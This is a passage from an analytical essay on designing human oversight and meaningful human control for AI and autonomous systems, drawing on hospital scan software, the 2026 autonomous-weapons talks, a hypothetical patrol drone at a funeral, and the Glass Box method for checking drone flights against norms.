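*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the task that the machine helps to perform, whereas the schemes described so far all treat the machine as the thing to be supervised. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It defines oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention by humans, aimed at reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task.

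The framework has two main layers. The task layer consists of the task, the AI system, the organisation around them and usually the people who use the system. The oversight layer consists of the work of overseeing, the people assigned to it, their organisation and any technology that helps them. Both layers therefore include technical, human and organisational factors, whereas the nine-block model gives each kind of factor its own row.

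Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. In the task layer, the software highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability, and a radiologist or emergency doctor decides what to do. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the software performs. They have limited time and their own software, which records diagnoses and flags possible errors. A designer using the nine-block model could easily overlook a fault in this auditing software, because the model's technical row is about the software that reads the scans.

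Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer often has to be divided further, into at least three parts:

- In real-time oversight, someone corrects, stops or overrides individual outputs before they cause harm. A radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient.
- In systemic oversight, someone looks at how the system performs over many cases and retrains or redesigns it, or changes how people work with it.
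- In compliance oversight, someone enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to order the retraining of a model.

Compliance oversight is defined as real-time monitoring, which hardly fits an officer who works through patient reports. A designer should set a separate schedule for the officer's review instead of copying the definition.

Overseers in each part follow the same loop of monitoring the task, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They also pass problems from one part to another. In the CT example, the radiologist overrides a wrong output, a governance committee restricts the software to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. One person can have several of these roles. The radiologist is in the task layer when she uses the software, but she is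 also a real-time overseer when she overrides it. A hospital that wrote "radiologist" in both places would see that it was relying on one person to make the diagnosis and to check it.

The layered structure draws on a six-level model of risk management that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed in 1997. His levels run from hazardous work at the bottom through staff, management and company to regulators and government. Gaube and colleagues take from him the idea that oversight is one safety layer within a larger arrangement and cannot deal with every risk. But they mostly describe the hospital's side of that arrangement. They treat regulators and legislators mainly as influences on the overseers, whereas Rasmussen gives them their own levels.

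As a result, the framework is weak on the matters that the governance row of the nine-block model covers well. Its measure of oversight is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. This is a sensible measure of safety, but a hospital could do well on it even if no outside body could demand an explanation. The loop also starts with signals from a task that is already under way, so decisions about buying and testing the software get little attention. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting AI agents, which may need built-in limits before deployment. Their division works best for a service that produces a steady stream of outputs, where errors can be corrected one at a time and patterns show up only over weeks.

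### How states divide the matter

States negotiating on autonomous weapons have used another division, which follows the weapon's life from development onwards. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) counted 128 states parties in support of the agreed elements.

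The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report a week later at a preparatory meeting. An automatic and unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, records his summary. He said the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, affirms that international humanitarian law applies, and requires control and human judgement, specifying how people exercise them. It also contains measures on responsibility and accountability. Other measures reduce risk at various stages of the weapon's life, because people must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

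The drafts describe these stages more concretely. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of 18 December, had rules on acquisition, testing, training, use and accountability. In its comments on the July 2026 draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) singled out two sets of provisions. The first would require states to test and evaluate a weapon before use, including in realistic and variable operational environments, and make sure that it identifies, selects and engages targets predictably and reliably enough. Such testing might have revealed that the weapon in the lorry case could not distinguish civilian lorries from military ones. The second listed practical measures for human judgement and control, and the ICRC warned states not to lose that level of detail.

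The final text differs from these drafts, which show what states were discussing. Austria told the preparatory meeting that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. One change was to the central phrase. In a United Nations transcript, Greece says it preferred the earlier wording of the paragraph on human judgement and control but could accept "control and human judgment" because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

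Dividing oversight by life-cycle stage separates procurement, which the nine-block model merges with everything else that happens before use. Procurement matters because it is when buyers specify how people will interact with a weapon and when states carry out legal reviews, according to a description of a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute event, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The evening before launch, a commander can still narrow the target criteria, but it is too late to add a decision log.

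However, the division gives little guidance on who within a state must do what. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should choose the forms and methods of human control themselves. Türkiye said, in another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of use. Two armies could therefore endorse the same report while one assigned a supervisor to each weapon in flight and the other relied entirely on limits set before launch.

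The legal status of human control was already an issue in the drafting. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that the chair presented changes to the draft at a consultation on 28 January, one of which moved human judgement and control from the part on existing law to the part on rules specific to autonomous weapons. The move could matter legally because states already have to follow existing law, while a new rule binds them only if they accept it.

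The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, the conference instead gave the expert group a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The group has to advise on the instrument's legal status in 2028, and a binding protocol is still possible. The convention works by consensus, and major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC regretted the outcome and, according to A News, pointed to a UN committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

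Designers of military systems therefore have no new treaty to comply with yet, but existing humanitarian law applies in full. The stages are still useful in procurement documents, as long as nobody presents the 2026 elements as binding.

### Matching the division to the system

The choice depends mainly on how long the system runs and how many organisations share responsibility for it. A short mission has a clear beginning and end, so the phases of the nine-block model fit it well. Marking each entry as control or oversight shows how much protection remains after launch.

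A continuous service has no overall "after" phase. People can review each output while the system produces the next one, and every update or new use raises the questions of the "before" phase again. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain. That safeguard disappears when the operator starts using the car to transport children, even though the software is unchanged.

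When several organisations are involved, the links between them are likely to be the weakest points. The findings on the Hawija strike had to pass from a national commission to a coalition that the Netherlands did not control. A hospital that finds a fault in its software depends on the vendor to correct it. Drawing the layers separately for each organisation helps, and the stages of the system's life can show where responsibility passes from one organisation to another.

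Many systems fit more than one row of the table below. The CT software is a continuous service and also involves a vendor, so the hospital needs the entries from both rows. For low-risk uses, such as a text adventure game, Manheim and Homewood accept that supervision may be unnecessary or not worthwhile, but they want developers to say so openly and explain why. This is also good practice for any layer a designer leaves out.

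| Kind of system | Layers to use | Phases to use | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short missions, such as a single flight of an autonomous weapon | Technical, socio-technical and governance, with each entry marked as control or oversight | Before, during and after one use of the machine, with a separate timeline for the whole mission | Whether the controls set before launch are sufficient if nobody can intervene afterwards |
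| Continuous services, such as software that reads hospital scans | Task layer and oversight layer, with real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, plus an outside forum | Each output, a regular review of accumulated results, and a fresh "before" phase for every update or new use | Whether the overseers can still do what the original design assumed |
| Several organisations involved, such as a military coalition or a hospital and its vendor | The three layers drawn separately for each organisation, with regulators and other shared forums above them | Stages of life from procurement to review, with a named organisation responsible for each | Whether findings reach the organisation that can act on them, and whether it is obliged to act |

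## What each layer must do for the system to respond to reasons

Even when every block of the grid has a suitable entry, the machine's behaviour may not respond to anything people care about. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts. A tester can check this by changing one reason, in reality or in simulation, and observing whether the machine's behaviour changes in time and in the right way.

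Suppose an army flies a patrol drone over a village, and one day the villagers hold a funeral in the square. The mourners give the army a reason to keep the drone away. If the drone flies the same route whether or not there is a funeral, it does not track that reason, even if everyone in the army would want it to.

### Tracking as a test

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based the condition partly on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action only if the process behind it can recognise strong reasons to act otherwise and follow them. An agoraphobic who sees that someone outside needs help, but cannot leave the house, lacks such a process.

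The other piece is Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose a viewer leaves the room during a Wimbledon final. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final, which the same player won. The viewer comes back, sees him win and switches off. He later wins this year's match too, so her belief is true and she had good grounds for it. But she would have believed it even if he had lost, so she did not know it. Nozick therefore also required that she would not hold the belief if it were false and would hold it if it were true. A weapon that looks for children near a target would likewise have to report them if they were there and not report them if they weren't.

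A good record is therefore weak evidence that a system responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it relied on snow in the background. Similarly, a drone may never have disturbed a funeral because its usual route happens to miss the square, without tracking any reason to stay away.

The test applies to facts as well as reasons. A drone fails it if it detects a crowd but has no instruction about crowds, or if it has a rule about funerals but can't recognise one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system is perfectly reliable and that someone has to set a reasonable threshold, but they say nothing about speed. Speed matters little for a tennis result, which stays true, but a funeral is over in a few hours. A usable test therefore needs a time limit, and the obvious one is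 that the system's behaviour must change while the reason still applies.

*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) applies a test of this kind to vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. The model had to decide whether an automated car should overtake a cyclist on a narrow road with double solid yellow lines or stay behind. The researchers asked with and without an explicit set of human reasons, and varied the time to collision with oncoming traffic, the presence of a car behind and the length of the wait. They compared the model's decisions rather than its explanations, because a model can give a plausible explanation that had no influence on its choice. Adding the reasons moved the decisions towards those that experts recommended, but the model was more sensitive to some circumstances than to others.

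The researchers had picked the model and prompting strategy that agreed best with the experts, so the result reflects a favourable case. They also wrote the reasons into the prompt themselves. The test therefore covers only the machine, and a car could pass it even if nobody gave it reasons on the road.

### What the test requires of each layer

The drone receives its reasons through other people. Let *r* be the reason, and let *G*, *S* and *M* stand for what the governance layer, the people in the socio-technical layer and the machine do with it. If *f* stands for the facts that the sensors report, the machine's behaviour is:

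*b* = *M*(*S*(*G*(*r*)), *f*)

If *G*, *S* or *M* gives the same result whether or not *r* holds, then *b* does not depend on *r* along this route. Each layer's result must therefore depend on whether *r* holds, and the form of that dependence differs between layers.

**Governance** determines whose reasons count and which prevail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that nobody can decide this in advance for all systems, because the answer depends on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. The mourners are a hard case because they neither designed nor deployed the drone. The drone can respond to their interests only if a law, a mandate or a commander gives those interests weight.

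Accounts differ on whether a system satisfies the tracking condition if it responds only to its commander's own priorities. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to gain an advantage. They consider the condition satisfied because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, however bad. Veluwenkamp, in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system must track normative reasons, meaning those that actually count in favour of an action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) follows him in holding that a system that responds only to what happens to move its principal is not under meaningful control.

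Veluwenkamp's reading is better for designing oversight. On the other reading, a drone would pass the test even if it hovered over the funeral because the commander didn't care about mourners. Governance rules should therefore specify which reasons count no matter who is in command.

**The people working with the machine** interpret those reasons for the case at hand and pass them on. Somebody has to notice the funeral. A rule about funerals may not specify how far away the drone must stay or whether the procession to the cemetery counts, so an operator turns the rule into an area, a height and a period. She also needs to know how to read the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a fuel gauge that always shows 10 per cent too much. It tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that doesn't.

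**The machine** has to represent the reason and act on it. If its software accepts permanent no-fly areas but no time limits, the operator can close the square for good or leave it open, but can't close it only for the funeral. For his dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) interviewed experts on automated vehicles and found that the relevant reasons depend on context and that several often apply at once. He then translated such reasons into a form that software can process and added a supervisory layer, which evaluates the car's possible paths against them while the existing planning and control software keeps running. He argues that tracking has to run through every component, from perception to control. For example, a planner can't give weight to mourners if the camera software has already discarded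 them as background.

The system can also respond to a reason that the machine itself cannot respond to. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Meaningful human control* (2021), apply the tracking condition to the combined system of humans and AI. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car unable to deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control if road planners gave it a separate lane. The army could likewise ban the drone from the square permanently. The ban would protect every funeral, but it would also keep the drone away when there is none, so it meets only one of Nozick's two conditions. That may be acceptable if patrolling the square is of little use.

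### Ordering reasons by their distance from the machine

Governance needs a way to order the reasons it admits. The philosophers Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed a scale that ranks them by how closely they influence the machine's behaviour. They started from the traffic psychologist John Michon's model, which divides driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control. They thought it set too low a standard, since a person with only a vague plan could count as controlling a car. They drew on Michael Bratman's distinction, in the philosophy of action, between proximal intentions, which concern what someone is doing now, and distal ones, which belong to longer plans. They also used Joseph Raz's argument that rules and norms are reasons.

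A driver can have several reasons for a single turn of the steering wheel, such as steering right, leaving the motorway, getting home and being rested for work the next day. Reasons nearer to the action are simpler and usually closer to it in time. More distant reasons are more general and affect the car only through the nearer ones. The reasons lie on a continuous scale, and only their relative position matters.

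The people whose reasons bear on a system's behaviour are typically at different distances from it. Drivers are close to a car's behaviour, while governments are far from it and express their reasons through laws. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that a company, a society or a state can be a controlling agent, provided that the system responds to its reasons. More automation can therefore increase human control if it makes the system respond better to those reasons.

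Their example is a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car responded well to the driver's immediate reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it did not respond to his more distant wish to arrive safely, and it could not tell that he was unable to intervene, which would have been a reason to slow down and stop in the emergency lane.

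As an illustration, they offer a simple rule for conflicts, under which the system follows the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In one of their stories, Lucy is driving home through fog when her car swerves around a wreck she has not seen, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to go straight on. In the other, John sees the accident and tries to drive past. The car overrides him, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distant than his plan to go home.

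The rule does not work well for the drone. An operator who sees the mourners and wants to turn away has a near reason, while the commander's plan to patrol the square all day is more distant. The rule favours the more distant reason, so the drone stays unless an institution has already set a norm that protects funerals and is more distant than the plan. The opposite rule, which favours near reasons, would let the operator turn away, but it would also let a curious operator fly low over the coffin. Distance does not show which reason is more important. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that other rules are possible and that reasonable people will disagree about which reasons a system should follow.

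The scale also cannot settle a conflict between two reasons at the same distance, such as a law protecting religious gatherings and another requiring patrols near a border. A governance layer therefore needs an order of priority and a named person who decides cases the order does not cover. Even a clear priority needs interpretation. In John's story, it is unclear whether the duty to rescue would still require him to stop and help if Lucy had already done so.

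These conflicts reveal a problem in the nine-block model. Block 8 requires the machine's feedback mechanism to keep it responding to the reasons of its human operators. The tracking condition also covers the reasons of designers, commanders and legislators, and the facts of the machine's surroundings. A drone that obeyed the curious operator would satisfy block 8 but fail the tracking condition, while one that refused her order because of a no-fly rule could do the reverse. A designer should reword the block so that the machine checks its behaviour against all the reasons that governance has admitted, in order of priority.

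### Whether governance is a separate layer

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum object that the scale, too, lacks an institutional level. Their best argument is that a scale of reasons does not include anyone who examines the system's behaviour. The scale would look the same in a country with a strong parliament as in one with no parliament.

The argument for the scale is that it already includes the state. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio define a driving system to include the traffic environment and the legal and political infrastructure, so laws and the bodies that make them are part of what has to respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also wrote that an appropriate system of social and legal rules is a necessary part of control. On this view, a separate governance layer counts the state twice. Santoni de Sio is an author on both sides, so the disagreement is probably more about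 which parts of control a model should show than about what control needs.

If the state forbids flights over funerals and the drone obeys, the drone tracks the state's reason. But the villagers may object that the rule leaves out weddings, and the rule does not provide anyone to hear them, change it, or check whether the drone obeys. Even if the state's wish to check the drone counts as one more distant reason on the scale, someone other than the drone has to do the checking, because the drone cannot carry out an inspection by changing its route.

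An institution therefore adds a procedure for admitting, revising and checking reasons. A separate layer adds nothing to the scale if the question is only whether the drone responds to the current rules. It becomes necessary when the rules have to keep up with changing reasons or people disagree about them.

In her thesis, Verdiesen repeated the complaint against three later attempts to make meaningful human control practical, including the one by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. She placed all three in the socio-technical layer and wrote that they disregard governance. This is too harsh on one of the three, Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. They want humans to remain able to act as a fail-safe, answer for attacks and make the moral decisions. By default, they require higher levels of human control over the selection and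 attack of targets. States could lower the level for a specific weapon and use only through an international agreement, which is a governance mechanism and belongs in block 1. Verdiesen's criticism is fairer for the period of use, since an agreement between states does not provide supervision of a weapon in flight.

### A reason that arrives too late

The scale has another limitation, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention as a strength. They imagine a vehicle on Mars that responds to a driver on Earth with a delay of about 14 minutes. The delay does not affect the scale, because the reasons stay in the same order. But some reasons expire, and the delay can make the vehicle respond to them too late.

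Suppose the funeral lasts from 10:00 to 14:00 and the army hears of it when it begins. Only headquarters can authorise a new no-fly area, which takes 6 hours. Briefing the operators takes another 40 minutes, and loading the area into the drone takes 10 minutes. The drone therefore begins to avoid the square at 16:50, almost three hours after the mourners have left.

Every layer worked, in that headquarters made the right decision, the operators understood it and the drone obeyed. If someone asks for the ban to end at 14:00 and that request takes equally long, the drone avoids the empty square until 20:50, having stayed away for exactly four hours but at the wrong time. An auditor who checked only whether each block was filled and each link carried its message would find nothing wrong. The auditor would also need to know how long each link takes.

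The design can track some funerals. If the villagers give a day's notice, the ban is ready long before the ceremony. In general, the system is in time when the delay along the whole chain is no longer than the notice it gets. The army therefore has to find a design for reasons that arrive without notice:

| Change of design | Drone avoids the square from | Part of the funeral protected |
|---|---|---|
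| None | 16:50 | None |
| Briefing and loading take no time | 16:00 | None |
| Authorisation takes 3 hours instead of 6 | 13:50 | 10 minutes |
| Headquarters authorises operators in advance to close an area for any funeral | 10:50 | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| As above, and the drone keeps away from any gathering until an operator has decided | 10:00, if it detects the crowd | All 4 hours |

Better software and training would not help much, because almost all of the delay is in the governance layer. Faster paperwork helps only a little. The solution is for headquarters to decide in advance how to treat funerals in general, and to leave each individual case to the operator. That leaves a gap of 50 minutes, which the last row closes with a cautious default. The drone can follow this default without recognising a funeral, because it only has to detect a group of people and wait while a person works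 out what they are doing.

This resembles a proposal for partly automated cars in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026). A car should track human reasons within its "moral operational design domain", the range of situations in which it can do so, and properly transfer control and responsibility to people when it leaves that range. For the drone, an unexplained crowd marks the edge of the range. However, the default depends on the drone being able to see a crowd and having a link to the operator.

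Not every weapon could use this solution. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that can circle over an area for up to nine hours searching for enemy radar, with no operator needed after activation. They worry about its limited ability to tell things apart when civilians may suddenly appear. A nine-hour flight could begin before a four-hour funeral and end after it. If the weapon can neither recognise the mourners nor receive a new limit, the operator can protect them only before launch, by setting a smaller area or a shorter flight.

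This solution also lets operators close areas for bad reasons, such as avoiding a difficult patrol. Headquarters can limit this by letting every closure lapse after a few hours unless the operator renews it, and by reviewing closures afterwards.

### What accountability afterwards adds

A review held after the funeral cannot make the drone respond to that funeral, because tracking concerns how the system would behave if a reason changed, and by then the behaviour is over. Accountability can still improve tracking in two indirect ways.

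The first is the incentive that comes from expecting a hearing. An officer who knows that an inspector will ask why an authorisation took six hours has a reason to sign sooner. This works only on people, since the drone does not anticipate an inquiry. It can also backfire, because the officer will take longer to sign if the inspector punishes wrong closures more severely than late ones.

The second route is to correct the system's next use. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes two ways automated driving systems improve. In distal updating, designers, regulators or society deliberately change the system from a distance. In proximal updating, drivers gain experience and the vehicle itself may learn. A review of the first funeral could lead to a distal update, such as advance permission to close an area.

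Calvert assumes that a vehicle using AI will learn to follow human reasons better. The husky classifier gives reason to doubt this, because a system learns whatever improves its results on the training data. For example, a drone trained on records of completed patrols might learn to cross the square faster.

The correction also has to be general enough to cover similar cases. If the review leads only to a ban on flights over this square on the day of the next funeral, the system will still miss a wedding in the neighbouring village. The review should change how new reasons reach the drone. Even then, a system that relies on reviews alone responds to reasons only from one use to the next, which is too late to protect the people at the first funeral.

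### Who has to understand the chain

Even if the drone responds to the right reasons in time, the tracing condition requires at least one person to have a technical and moral understanding of the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that this requirement ensures somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, and does more than identify someone to blame.

Tracking cannot identify who is responsible on its own, as Veluwenkamp's work also shows. On many consequentialist theories, whatever makes the world better is a reason for everyone. Sparing the mourners would then be as much the manufacturer's reason as the commander's, so the drone's response to it would not show which of them is responsible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* accepts that this is a problem for any account that bases responsibility on tracking alone. An army can avoid it by assigning responsibility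 to a person who understands the system.

The funeral shows how easily that understanding can be missing. The engineers know that a new area takes 10 minutes to load. The officer who signs the authorisation may believe that it takes effect immediately. The operator knows how long her briefing lasted, but not when the request reached headquarters. None of them knows that the whole chain takes 6 hours and 50 minutes.

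A tester cannot tell from watching the machine whether anyone understands the whole chain. In driving-simulator experiments, Suryana found that behavioural data could capture some aspects of tracking but were not enough to infer tracing. A tester has to ask the people involved what they know and what they believe they are responsible for.

Even a well-trained commander may struggle to decide whether to use an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who listed what a general would have to consider first. The list includes the weapon's ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the risk that the enemy will tamper with it, and whether the staff can switch it off immediately.

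Part of the burden therefore falls on others. Van den Hoven argues that pilots must check before a flight whether their systems will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check impossible or unduly difficult. Before launch, the drone's operator would ask how long it would take to keep the drone away from the square if a funeral began there. She can answer only if the engineers have told her the loading time and headquarters has told her how long it takes to decide.

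## Turning values into rules that can be checked before and after use

A rule that closes the airspace over a village square protects a funeral there only if people can check that the drone stayed out. The Glass Box method is a way of writing rules so that people can check whether they were followed. Andrea Aler Tubella, Virginia Dignum and two colleagues proposed it in 2019 for intelligent systems in general. Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021), in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, adapted it to military surveillance drones. They treat the drone as a black box, a machine whose inner workings nobody can inspect, and build visible checks around it. In an interpretation stage, people turn values into norms and norms into requirements. In an observation stage, they check the drone's behaviour against those requirements.

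### From value to requirement

Values such as privacy and safety are too general to check, so people translate them into norms, which prescribe or forbid courses of action, and then into requirements specific enough to test. They use as many levels of norms as they need. At each level, they judge that fulfilling the lower norm "counts as" fulfilling the higher one in a given context, and they record that judgement so that others can dispute it.

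Verdiesen and colleagues want everyone involved in the deployment to take part, ideally with legal advice and with the operators whose procedures the norms will regulate. Some norms, such as a maximum flying height, apply to almost any flight. Others depend on the drone's purpose, since privacy may matter most for a delivery drone and ecological sustainability for one that watches birds. Each new context therefore needs new norms. Verdiesen and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes the organisation think about the risks of each situation. It also adds work, and a unit that flies over ten villages a week will be tempted to copy the norms from the previous village.

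Requirements may refer only to things that people can observe from outside the machine. Verdiesen and colleagues justify this restriction on the grounds that manufacturers often keep their software secret, and that the people who have to act on the results may lack the training to follow a check of the drone's internal logic. Secrecy is a weaker reason for an army than for most users, because an army can demand access to the software when it buys the drone. The lack of training is a stronger reason, since a member of parliament can understand a map showing a flight path and a closed area. Norms about observable behaviour also remain usable when engineers replace the software. The disadvantage is that a drone can pass every check for the wrong reason, like the image classifier that relied on snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies.

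The method's adaptation to drones also includes norms for the operators. Verdiesen and colleagues treat a flight as a process that involves both people and a machine, so their requirements cover safety checks before take-off, authorisations and human review of the footage. If a planner loads last week's boundary, for example, the drone can follow its instructions and still enter a closed area. Checking the flight against a norm for the drone would reveal the crossing, and checking whether the planner confirmed the boundary's date, as a second norm could require, would also reveal the cause.

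### Asking experts for their values

The values at the top of the hierarchy have to come from outside the method. Verdiesen drew them out with the Value Deliberation Process, a structured discussion that Pigmans published in 2020. It resembles the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts answer questions over several rounds until they agree. Participants in the Value Deliberation Process instead talk to each other directly and try to understand each other's views, without having to agree.

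Verdiesen ran the process online because of the COVID-19 pandemic. A pilot with eight researchers produced no usable results because she could not link its two questionnaires, a fault she then corrected. She invited 33 experts on autonomous weapons or related subjects, and 14 took part in two sessions. They came from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, a non-governmental organisation, research, policymaking and industry. She could use only 12 participants' answers, because one had not completed the first questionnaire in time and another had completed the second before the discussion.

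The participants read the road-clearing scenario up to the point where the weapon detects movement behind a rock. They wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of each option and ranked the options. Next they chose the values relevant to each option, discussed them, and ranked the options again. A Borda count, which adds up the positions that each option receives, produced the group's ranking:

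| Option | Rank before discussion | Rank after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A. The weapon recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them | 1 | 1 |
| B. It recognises the weapons and asks permission to fire | 2 | 2 |
| E. It identifies the people by facial recognition with 99 per cent confidence and asks permission to fire | 3 | 3 |
| C. It recognises the weapons and fires by itself | 4 | 5 |
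| D. It identifies the people with 99 per cent confidence and fires by itself | 5 | 4 |
| F. None of the options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

The evidence is too weak to support Verdiesen's conclusion that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options. Only two neighbouring options changed places, and with 12 people, a few small changes could be enough to cause that. Most participants said they had not meant to change their ranking, and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion. The more useful result is that in both rounds, the participants preferred all three options in which the weapon did not fire on its own to the two in which it did.

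The participants chose from a list of 16 values that Verdiesen had prepared, marking safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability as relevant. When asked what was missing, they named distinction, necessity and precaution, among others. These are central ideas in the law of war, which requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take precautions to spare civilians. A designer who repeats the exercise should therefore ask an open question before showing anyone a list.

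In the discussion, an expert in computer vision thought 99 per cent confidence was too uncertain, while military participants thought it made the system more reliable. They could all have agreed to a norm containing that figure while meaning different things by it.

Verdiesen asked four other experts to review the results. The two who replied said they could use the results in their work, which is evidence of usefulness but not of accuracy. She did not turn the values into norms. She is convinced that this can be done, but leaves the question of how far to further research. The next part of her project took its norms from existing operational rules at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, so nobody has yet traced a value from this panel to a requirement.

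### The simulated drone flight

For the simulation, the researchers replaced the weapon with an unarmed drone that gathers intelligence, because some of those involved were not comfortable working on a weapon. They used three norms:

- The flight path must not cross a restricted operating zone, which is airspace closed to the drone.
- The drone must avoid an electronic warfare threat, an area where an enemy may interfere with its signals.
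- The drone must remain within its area of operation.

They modelled the procedures around the flight as Coloured Petri Nets, which represent a process as states and events, with tokens that mark how far the process has got. An event can occur only when the necessary tokens are in place, and it then moves the process on. A token is added only when an observation is positive, so the model can show whether the procedure ran correctly. The researchers drew on conversations with experts at the Dutch ministry and on an American military handbook for unmanned aircraft.

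The planning process before the flight has five steps:

1. Planners check that they have a map and that the weather is suitable. If not, they request a map or replan the mission.
2. They check the criteria for the area of operation, the restricted zone and the electronic warfare threat. If they do not know the boundaries of the area of operation, for example, they request them.
3. They calculate the flight path.
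4. They seek approval. If the answer is no, they must resolve the reason before continuing.
5. They request a drone and fly the mission, and the drone then returns to the pool.

After the flight, evaluators manually check whether it met the three norms and, at the same time, compare the path flown with the path planned. Both results go into a debrief report, where breaches can serve as lessons for the next mission.

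In Verdiesen's description, planners check the criteria before anyone has calculated the route, which may be a weakness. They can confirm that they know where the restricted zone is, but not that the route avoids it. The person who approves the mission may notice a bad route, but a separate check between steps 3 and 4 would be safer.

The researchers simulated only the procedure and did not test a drone, a sensor or a crew. Verdiesen describes two ways to evaluate the model but does not report results from either. A software tool could compute every state the model can reach and look for faults, or experts in drone missions could compare the model with actual practice. The simulation therefore shows that someone can write down norms before a flight and check them afterwards in a consistent procedure. It does not show how many violations the procedure would catch or how often it would raise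 a false alarm. Verdiesen and colleagues call it a toy example, although they also write that such a process can "guarantee" human oversight.

### A restricted zone, from value to verdict

The simulation contains no distances, so the distance in this example is invented. Suppose an army wants to protect the privacy of people in a village, and bars its surveillance drone from flying within 1,000 metres of the village square.

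| Step | Rule | Result for one flight |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Respect the villagers' privacy | Nobody can check this directly |
| Norm | The drone must not enter the restricted zone, a circle with a radius of 1,000 m around the square | The checks below decide this |
| Requirement for planners | Use that day's boundary and plan no closer than 1,200 m to the square | Correct boundary, closest planned point 1,250 m: met |
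| Requirement for the drone | Record its position every 5 seconds | Complete log: met |
| Check of logged positions | No position is closer than 1,000 m | Closest position 1,080 m: met |
| Comparison with the plan | Report any deviation of more than 100 m | Deviation of 170 m: reported |
| Verdict | | Norm met, deviation to explain |

The two checks after the flight give different results, so both are useful. The wind blew the drone 170 metres towards the village, but the planners' margin kept it out of the zone. On a route along the edge of the circle, the same wind would have taken it to 830 metres from the square.

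The verdict also depends on how often the drone records its position. Suppose it flies at 20 metres per second, and two consecutive logged positions are the same distance *d* from the square and a distance *s* apart. If it flew straight between them, its closest distance to the square was:

√(*d*² − (*s*/2)²)

With a record every minute, *s* is 1,200 metres. Two consecutive positions 1,100 metres from the square would both pass the check, but the drone would have come within about 922 metres of the square and spent almost 39 seconds inside the zone. With a record every 5 seconds, at least seven positions would have been inside the zone, and the evaluators would have found the violation.

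Recorded positions also contain errors. If the log is accurate to 30 metres, a closest position of 1,010 metres does not show whether the drone entered the zone. The method's observation stage ends with either confirmation that the flight followed the rules or evidence of a violation. A designer needs to add a third result, "undecided", and make someone responsible for then looking for better evidence, such as a radar track.

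The norm on electronic warfare needs this second source even more. An enemy who interferes with satellite navigation can make the drone log positions where it never was, so the log is least reliable in the area the drone had to avoid.

### When the norm is met but the value is not

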